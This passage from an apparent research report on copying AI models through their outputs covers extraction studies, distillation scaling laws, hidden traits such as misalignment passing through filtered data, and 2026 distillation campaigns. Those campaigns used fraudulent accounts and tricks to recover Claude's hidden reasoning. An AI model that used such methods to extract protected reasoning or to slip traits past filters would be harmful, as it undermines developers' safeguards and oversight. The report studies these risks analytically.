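The number of answers an outsider can collect and the gap in ability between the oracle and the imitator should both limit how well the outsider can copy the oracle. Researchers have varied both factors, though with teachers much weaker than a superintelligent oracle. The results depend heavily on what the imitator's base model can do before it is trained on any answers.

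### Copies for a few hundred dollars

Early extraction studies mostly targeted image classifiers. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) assumed an attacker who knew neither the target's design nor its training data. They trained four target classifiers, for objects, bird species, indoor scenes and grades of diabetic eye disease, and queried them with images from large public collections. One collection's categories covered only 1% of the 200 bird species, so most of its images showed other things. Copies trained on the answers to such unrelated images still worked well. They also made what they considered a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30.

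An attacker who already has relevant questions needs far fewer answers. In the ten-class photograph experiment described earlier, Jagielski and colleagues reached 86.5% accuracy with 4,000 queries and ordinary training. When the imitator also learned from unlabelled photographs, it reached 88.0% with 250 queries, so the photographs reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of at least 16. An oracle's customer may have a similar advantage, since lists of proteins are much easier to get than molecules that bind to them.

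Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) extended the attack to language models in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. BERT is a Google language model with public weights, which developers at the time adapted to particular tasks with a little extra training. The attackers also started from BERT and trained it on the target's answers. They made their queries from Wikipedia sentences, often scrambled into nonsense questions. The costs in the table are estimates based on Google's prices for similar services.

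| Task | Queries | Cost | Original's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

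The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the passage-finding task, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The $5 copy is worse than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1.

Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries for each task. In the passage-finding task, the copy scored 72.4 with a tenth of the queries in the table and 89.4 with ten times the number in the table. Its gap to the original fell from 18.2 points to 4.5 and then to 1.2, so each tenfold increase closed about three-quarters of the remaining gap. In the sentence-pair task, the same increases raised the copy's score from 68.0 to 77.8 and then only to 79.3, which is still 6.5 points short of the original. The attackers had made those pairs by replacing three words of a Wikipedia sentence at random. Such pairs probably miss many of the distinctions that the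 test requires, so adding more of them eventually stops helping.

When Krishna and colleagues withheld the target's scores and trained copies on its labels alone, the copies lost less than one point in the three tasks tested, whereas in chess the loss was hundreds of Elo points. The three tasks have only two or three possible labels, and BERT already had most of the language skill they require.

Replacing BERT with XLNet, a stronger base model, raised the passage-finding score from 86.1 to 89.2 with the same answers, nearly as much as the attackers gained by collecting ten times as many answers. A small network with no general language training scored only 58.9 when trained on the same questions and answers. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to the task's real questions, so it was large enough to do much better, but it lacked the background that let BERT learn from odd questions.

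### Budgets for newer language models

Zhang and colleagues varied the budget for GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial teacher that hides its reasoning. A writer model trained on R1's traces supplied the missing reasoning, and the imitator was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Queries to the teacher | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned imitator) | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
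| 10,000 | 77.6 | 43.7 |
| 15,000 | 80.8 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini itself | 91.4 | 85.1 |

Ten thousand queries cost $173.28. Training on the smallest set of answers lowered the imitator's score on MATH500, so a trial with a few thousand answers can fail even when a larger one would succeed.

Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, MATH500 accuracy rose at a rate of about 5.5 points per doubling. At that rate, the imitator would match its teacher after about 57,000 queries, costing roughly $1,000. The same calculation for JEEBench gives more than ten trillion queries. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both curves were flattening and differences of a point or two may be noise. Still, they show that a log of answers can be nearly sufficient for copying one ability while being useless for closing the remaining gap in another. The curves also don't isolate the teacher's contribution, since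 R1's traces alone had brought the imitator to the same 43.7% on JEEBench.

Larger query budgets brought no general benefit in a broader test. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. When the imitator trained directly on the teacher's responses, its average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics stayed about the same at all three budgets. Accuracy rose slightly with a method that also taught the imitator to prefer the teacher's responses to its own. It fell with two methods that constructed their own queries, most sharply in one of them between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

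Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each method collects and uses answers. Another likely reason is that the imitator came from the same model family and had already been trained by its developer to follow instructions, so answers to a mixed set of general questions would have drawn out little ability that it didn't already show. Gudibande and colleagues also found in 2023 that adding more of ChatGPT's replies did little to improve broad ability, while using a larger base model helped.

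### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for distillation, using teachers and imitators of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured performance by cross-entropy loss on web text, where lower is better. For ordinary training without a teacher, the loss is

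L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are fitted constants. For an imitator with N_S parameters, trained on D_S tokens from a teacher whose loss is L_T, the law becomes

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′,

where G = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁).

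Under this law, the imitator's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The shortfall shrinks as the imitator gets larger or trains on more tokens. G makes it grow as the teacher improves, since a better teacher is harder to match. L̃_S is the loss the same imitator would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, so L_T/L̃_S compares how well the teacher and the imitator learn. G follows one power law when the teacher is the weaker learner and another when it is the stronger one, changing where the ratio equals d₁. The remaining constants set how steep each power law is and how sharply G changes between them. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

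A simplified example with made-up constants shows how a better teacher can produce a worse imitator. Suppose the imitator's loss exceeds the teacher's loss, L_T, by a shortfall of K/L_T², where K stands for everything to do with the imitator. With K = 4, lowering the teacher's loss from 3 to 2 lowers the imitator's loss from 3.44 to 3.00. Lowering the teacher's loss further to 1.5 raises the imitator's loss to 3.28, because the shortfall grows by more than the teacher's loss falls. If a larger imitator or a longer log reduces K to 1, the same improvement in the teacher from 2 to 1.5 lowers the imitator's loss from 2.25 to 1.94.

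The teacher's size and training data affect the imitator only through the teacher's loss. According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the amount of training the imitator gets stays below a limit that rises with the imitator's size. With enough data, ordinary training does equally well. Jagielski and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit this pattern. With about 130,000 images, one imitator design had the right category among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time when trained on the target model's answers and 83.5% when trained on public labels. With all 1.3 million images, the figures were 94.3% and 93.7%, so the lead fell from 1.3 percentage points to 0.6.

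Both conditions would favour an oracle's customer. The owner has already paid for the oracle, and ordinary training cannot catch up because no public labels exist for questions that only the oracle can answer.

The law itself is harder to apply to an oracle. The imitators learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which a deliverables-only oracle would withhold. The law also measures ability by how well a model predicts ordinary web text. An oracle that predicted that text perfectly would have a loss of E, and also being able to design new drugs would not lower its loss.

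### When a stronger teacher makes a worse imitator

Researchers call this harm from too good a teacher the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best size for a teacher grows roughly in proportion to the imitator's size. Busbridge and colleagues treat this relationship as a special case. They think the gap is in learning capacity, which depends on both a model's size and how well it trains. In their experiments, the imitator's predictions always diverged further from the teacher's as the teacher improved, until the imitator could no longer benefit from the improvement.

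The same problem appears when language models learn from written reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models of up to 3 billion parameters often did better when trained on short reasoning, or on a smaller teacher's reasoning, than on a strong teacher's long reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 8 points higher on competition mathematics when trained on a mix of long and short reasoning than on long reasoning alone. Models that specialised in mathematics usually had less trouble learning from strong teachers than general models did, while models that had not yet learned to follow instructions had more trouble than those that had.

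The capacity gap seems to be weak protection against copying an oracle, because a trainer can overcome it. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has only 1.5 billion parameters and started from a base model specialised in mathematics, solved 81.4% of MATH500 after training on about 800,000 of R1's examples. This roughly fits the scaling law, since a longer log of answers reduces the imitator's shortfall. A trainer could also use a bigger imitator or ask the oracle for simpler answers.

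The gap may not appear at all when the imitator trains on answers without reasoning. A small model can find a strong reasoner's long trace hard to follow, but an answer such as the name of a molecule is equally short whether a strong or a weak model chose it. In the chess experiments, giving Stockfish ten times as long per judgement changed a small imitator's puzzle score by less than a point. The rule connecting questions to answers may still be too complicated for a small imitator to learn. A better teacher would then bring no benefit but would do little harm.

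### Large gains from a thousand examples

Some of the best-known results in distillation used very small logs. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Google model's reasoning and answers to them. Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the mathematics competition used to test R1's imitators, and afterwards it solved 15. Training on all 59,000 examples instead gave 16, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11. The selected examples therefore helped nearly as much as the full set, although a difference of one or two problems out of 30 may be luck.

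*LIMO*, by Ye and colleagues (2025), reported 57% on the same competition after training a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 examples. An older Qwen model of the same size scored only about 10% after training on the same examples. The two base models differed mainly in how much good mathematical text they had learned from beforehand. Ye and colleagues concluded that the examples teach a model to use knowledge it already has.

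The most striking evidence for elicitation comes from training on wrong answers. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on long reasoning traces with wrong final answers was only about 3 percentage points less accurate than one trained on correct traces. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy much more. Since wrong answers did so little harm, the imitator can't be learning much mathematics from them. It seems to be learning to work at length, check its steps and try another approach when one fails.

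Distillation can do more than elicit abilities the imitator already has, at least with larger logs. Javaheri and colleagues found that it let imitators occasionally solve problems they could not solve before. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported much the same when they compared one of R1's imitators with its base model over many attempts. Still, most of the gain from the first thousand examples probably comes from elicitation.

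All of these logs contained reasoning. An imitator would learn nothing about how to check its steps from a thousand answers without reasoning, so an oracle's owner cannot use the small numbers of examples in *s1* and *LIMO* to judge how many deliverables are safe to release.

### How to test whether an ability is new

If an imitator solves a problem that its base model failed, a researcher can test whether the ability is new by giving the base model many more attempts. If the base model has probability p of solving the problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail a single test, but it has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. If distillation raises p from 0.001 to 0.5, it has made an existing ability more reliable.

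This test needs problems that a model is unlikely to solve by guessing. With only ten candidate molecules, any model will eventually name the right one by chance. Success on a suitable problem shows that the base model already had the ability, but 1,000 failures don't show that it lacked it, because it might still succeed with a better prompt or a million attempts. The researcher should therefore also try worked examples and hints before calling an ability new.

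A second check is to replace the strong teacher's examples with a weak teacher's examples, the base model's own best attempts, or deliberately wrong answers in the same format. If the same base model still gets most of the improvement, the strong teacher's knowledge was not responsible for that part. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with R1's traces alone was a check of this kind.

The most convincing test of whether imitators learn something new from the answers would use knowledge that the base model cannot have. Researchers could invent a rule for how fictional molecules bind to a fictional protein, program a teacher to apply it, and train imitators on different numbers of the teacher's answers. The rule would not be in the base model's training data, so no prompt could bring it out beforehand. An imitator that correctly predicted the binding of new molecules would have learned the rule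 from the answers, and the smallest set that worked would show how many answers it needed. A simple invented rule would probably be much easier to learn than real chemistry, so researchers would need to try increasingly complex rules.

The chess experiments come close to this design. Ruoss and colleagues' networks started with no knowledge of chess, and 17 million of Stockfish's labels were too few to keep the larger networks from memorising them. By contrast, a thousand examples made a language model much better at competition mathematics.

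### Extrapolating to an oracle

None of these experiments with language models used a teacher whose abilities went far beyond human writing. The teachers solved examination problems and wrote short programs, and the imitators' base models had been trained on millions of pages about both. This is the most favourable case for elicitation. A drug company would pay most for the oracle's answers that drew on chemistry nobody had written down, and an imitator's base model might have no such knowledge to elicit.

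The imitator could then need closer to the millions of answers used in chess than to the thousand in *s1*. It would probably need fewer than in chess, because a base model that already knows ordinary chemistry has a large advantage over an untrained network. The size of the reduction depends on how far the oracle's chemistry departs from ordinary chemistry. An outsider could not know this in advance, and the owner might not know it either. The scaling law is not enough to determine the number, because the teachers and imitators used to derive it all learned from the same kind of web text.

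Whether a log of an oracle's answers is long enough to train an imitator also depends on when the training happens. Krishna and colleagues got a better copy from the same log just by starting from a better base model. A log that is too short today might be long enough in a few years, if other developers' models have learned most of the missing chemistry by then. The oracle's owner could stop answering new questions but could not take back the answers already in the log.

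## Traits and abilities that pass to an imitator without being asked for

Since 2025, researchers have found several cases in which imitators learned the subject of the answers they were trained on and also picked up a preference, habit or skill that no single answer showed. An owner who checks each of the oracle's answers before sending it out will normally ask only whether that answer, such as a molecule or a proof, is dangerous in itself. This check can miss what an imitator learns beyond the subject of the answers.

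### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, using a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before each request), then asked it only for numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request from its own version of the experiment, in which the teacher sees 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and has to continue with up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. The imitator starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on the remaining requests and replies, without the system prompt.

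Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that imitators of the teacher that preferred owls named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues saw similar transfer through computer code and worked mathematics. They also trained some broadly misaligned teachers, which passed on their misalignment through number sequences even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

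*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owl preference did not transfer when the teacher and imitator came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. So whatever the numbers carry seems to depend mostly on quirks that the two models share.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this control. A model with only two weights illustrates the idea. Its output for an input (a, b) is a times the first weight plus b times the second. Training the teacher to love owls raises its first weight by 1 and its second by 2, so its output on the unrelated input (3, −1) rises by 3 − 2 = 1. An imitator that starts with the teacher's original weights is then trained to match that output. A small training step changes its weights in proportion to the input, say by 0.3 and −0.1. The second weight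 has moved the wrong way, but the overlap with the teacher's change is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, which is positive, so on balance the imitator has moved in the same direction as the teacher.

If an imitator and its teacher start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly, the imitator's first training step cannot point against that change, whatever the input. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and J the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's output shifts by JΔ, and the imitator's first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that step with Δ is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. An imitator with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because most of the difference between its output and the teacher's is unrelated to Δ.

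The proof covers a small change in the teacher and one step by the imitator, whereas real training takes thousands of steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run. Their network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained only on the ten. The imitator, with the same starting weights, trained only to match the three spare outputs, and only on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, though the average overlap was very small. When they removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the imitator still matched the spare outputs as well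 as before.

In language models, the trait is often quite simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a system prompt about loving cats works much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the imitator learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated favourite, and imitators did not acquire those preferences either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why transfer mostly fails between different models.

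### More data, and text that says the opposite

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a filter for meaning could stop the effect. They had a GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for certain animals repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The difference was 11 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

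The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins. The paraphrases kept the insults, but the imitator's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points, though a person reading the training data would have expected it to fall.

Researchers disagreed for some months about whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that limits the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. The number of directions is called the rank. Blank and colleagues saw the effect with LoRA but not when they trained all the weights freely, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concluded that the effect depends on LoRA. Feng and colleagues have since shown that this conclusion was wrong. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, an imitator trained without restriction named cats 3% of the time, and one limited to rank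 1 did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, unrestricted training also transferred the preference strongly.

The additional sequences had to be new. Training high-rank imitators 40 times on 10,000 sequences had less effect than training them twice on 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that an imitator can memorise a small log, while a large one pushes it towards a simpler explanation of the data that includes the teacher's bias. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also found traits easier to detect in imitators trained on more examples. If an imitator shares the oracle's ancestry, someone who collects the millions of answers needed to copy the oracle's skill in chemistry would therefore also make it more likely that hidden traits pass to the imitator.

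### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied how closely teacher and imitator were related. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models with fully public training histories. For each pair, they trained many imitators on number sequences from a teacher that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control imitators whose teachers had no animal preference. The table shows the share of runs in which the imitator gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical gain in those runs. By chance, that share would rarely exceed about 5%.

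| Teacher and imitator | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the imitators had become worse at ordinary text. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between base models, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports the same pattern.

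Traits passed between different models more often when imitators learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which a deliverables-only oracle would withhold. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, the probabilities can reveal the teacher's preference for words like "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred once the researchers excluded animal names from the training loss.

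Traits may also pass between model families through ordinary prose. Draganov and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, had it answer everyday questions, and removed every answer that a judge model linked to the country. The preference still reached imitators from other families. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people and judge models could often identify these by reading. This route is less mysterious than the one in the owl example, and harder to rule out for an outsider's imitator. *Imprinting* (2026) studies a similar shift in behaviour across model families, using only task answers that had passed a filter for correctness.

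### Skills that no answer displayed

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills can pass to an imitator as a fondness for owls can. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words with 95.2% accuracy. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions, and the researchers removed anything about counting or spelling. An imitator built from the same base model and trained only on the text of the answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. In a first version, with a slightly different training setup, the imitator reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the untuned model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

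The base model could already count letters a little, so this is partly elicitation. Another experiment tested a skill that was certainly new. A teacher learned to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights from its four inputs, and its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. An imitator trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated word lists and answers explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. An imitator trained only on the text learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

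Withholding probabilities also made a conditional habit much harder to transfer. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Imitators trained on 90,000 number sequences with probabilities did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. An imitator trained on text alone reached at most 17.0%, and it needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many.

Ancestry also mattered for skills. Nemotron, a model from a different family, counted letters with 9.5% accuracy after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its control. It could learn the skill, since direct training on counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

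Even without hidden signals, an imitator can gain an ability that nobody asked for. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (ICLR 2026) found that training on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded model can make a weaker model more capable of hazardous tasks.

### When the teacher's ability is suppressed

Under other conditions, an imitator does not acquire an unwanted ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous ability. They also trained a comparison model on the English alone. In a second version, the model learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted abilities.

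Researchers trained a bilingual model in English and Korean to give the same outputs as an English-only model, until the two were almost indistinguishable. The bilingual model still retained some of its underlying Korean ability. When the researchers trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps, it recovered the language far faster than the English-only model learned it. An imitator that started with random weights and was trained to give the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

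A developer who wants to remove an ability usually has no clean comparison model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next suppressed the ability with existing "unlearning" methods. One of these trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on unwanted material. In the arithmetic experiment, a model trained this way was 80% accurate on addition and subtraction and 1.3% accurate on multiplication and division, but a little retraining would have restored the lost skill. Lee and colleagues then distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random weights. The imitator kept the wanted skills and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

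A less effective suppression method (62% and 6.8%) produced a less resistant imitator, so the quality of the suppression limits what distillation can achieve.

Training a new network takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it by distillation. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair then took more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computation. Resistance also improved when they repeated the test on a 2-billion-parameter Google model with questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, but general exam performance fell by about 5%, which they attribute to too little distillation data.

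### Ancestry and content in an oracle's answers

These imitators learned from full output probabilities and still failed to acquire the suppressed ability, which is encouraging evidence that a model's outputs don't always give away everything it can do. But Lee and colleagues changed the teacher itself, whereas an owner who only screens questions and answers leaves the oracle's ability intact. The oracle can then draw on that ability in any answer.

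Suppression would also be harder in chemistry because drug design and poison design overlap, whereas a model can write good English without having learned Korean. If the permitted answers use the shared chemical knowledge, an imitator can learn it from their content, whatever base model it was built from. An outsider would also start from a pretrained model, and suppressing an ability in the oracle doesn't remove abilities that model already has.

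Hidden traits depend much more on ancestry than abilities do. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses this contrast to look for unknown traits. It trains the same base model separately on each of several datasets written by one teacher. The resulting weight changes add different abilities, because the tasks need different ones, but share the teacher's trait.

An imitator would probably inherit few of an oracle's hidden traits if an outsider built it on another developer's base model. The risk is greater if the outsider starts from an open model that the oracle's developer released from the same line. It is greatest when the developer's own staff train the imitator. Redwood Research's proposal, described earlier, was to train a trusted model on a suspect model's filtered records, and the two would often share a base model. Filtering for suspicious content would not catch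 a trait carried by numbers or word choice.

The form of the deliverable should also affect whether traits pass to the imitator. A teacher that writes numbers or paraphrases can choose among many acceptable replies, and its choices can carry the trait. If a question has one correct answer, such as which of ten molecules binds best, an accurate oracle gives the same answer whatever its preferences. Designing a new molecule or writing a long program leaves far more room for those preferences to affect the answer. Researchers have not yet compared these two kinds of task directly, and most of their experiments used small models and simple traits, such as a favourite animal.

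## The record of commercial models copied through their answers

Since early 2025, American AI developers have accused other companies, most of them Chinese, of collecting their models' answers in bulk and training on them. Nearly all the figures come from the accusers, who hold the server logs. The models allegedly copied were only months ahead of their imitators, so these cases are weak evidence about imitating a superintelligent oracle. They are better evidence of how many answers outsiders can collect despite the owner's efforts to stop them.

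### First accusations

Suspicion began with DeepSeek-R1, which OpenAI started investigating with Microsoft shortly after its release in January 2025, according to TechInformed. Later that year, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026) quoted this finding in testimony to the committee. In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of using new, disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences. Bloomberg News reviewed the memo, and Taipei Times (2026) reported on it.

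Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini models. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, but these prompts told Gemini to write its internal reasoning in the user's language. They covered so many kinds of task that Google thought someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it noticed the campaign in real time and kept the full reasoning hidden. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, so the practice is not limited to China.

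Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave much larger figures eleven days later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's response) to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

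DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Finally, it gave Claude finished responses and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them and write it out step by step. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt missing reasoning in much the same way in their experiments, but DeepSeek had the teacher model, Claude, write it.

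Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, collected over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude on coding, data analysis, images and tasks in which a model uses tools or operates a computer. Later it also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges on coding and tool use. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently had a system that could collect answers from any teacher model, and considered the newest one worth switching to immediately.

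### The figures grow to 190 million

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. On 10 June 2026 it wrote to two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The exchanges averaged 640,000 a day across roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Lawfare reported that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind.

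By September, Anthropic had counted far more. It published the following figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' own requests |
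| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, partly from customers' own requests |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning reasoning traces for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its users' conversations and coding sessions |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's count covers part of the same period as the June letter, so adding the 28.8 million would count many exchanges twice.

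Earlier calculations about an oracle assumed a million questions a day. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day for three months and at its peak sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 requests a day per account, which an ordinary customer with an automated coding tool might also send. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

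The training logs were smaller than the number of exchanges suggests. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already captured. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software, and Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of answers. However, an exchange can contain much more than a label in the chess experiments. Ruoss and colleagues used 80 times as many labels as there are exchanges in the table, but each label was a single probability of winning, while a coding session can run to thousands of tokens.

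Anthropic's September total is about 12 times its February total. Copying probably increased, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, and the two counts cover different companies and periods. Neither count includes undetected campaigns. Anthropic describes the typical campaign as huge numbers of repetitive prompts about a few subjects, sent through coordinated accounts. A trainer who asked fewer and more varied questions would be harder to detect, and nobody knows how many such trainers there are or how good their imitators became.

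### Efforts to recover the hidden reasoning

Most of the companies in the table wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic does not give customers in full. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Anthropic's system returns a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that Claude can resume it in a later request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into readable text. A laboratory that Anthropic does not name tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

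OpenAI reported a similar campaign against its own models, which began in the first week of July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

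The companies evidently valued the models' reasoning, since they went to considerable trouble to get it when they could already collect the answers. That fits the experiments with language models, in which imitators usually learned much more from traces than from answers alone. An owner who released only deliverables would withhold the material these companies tried hardest to get. But their interest in reasoning does not show that the answers were useless to them, since a company that could get both would take both.

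Some of the training data came from questions that other people had asked. For ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, returned the replies as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from services that resell access to Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, probably to collect its users' exchanges. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An oracle's answers to honest customers could likewise reach someone training an imitator through any intermediary that keeps a copy.

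### The joint advisory of September 2026

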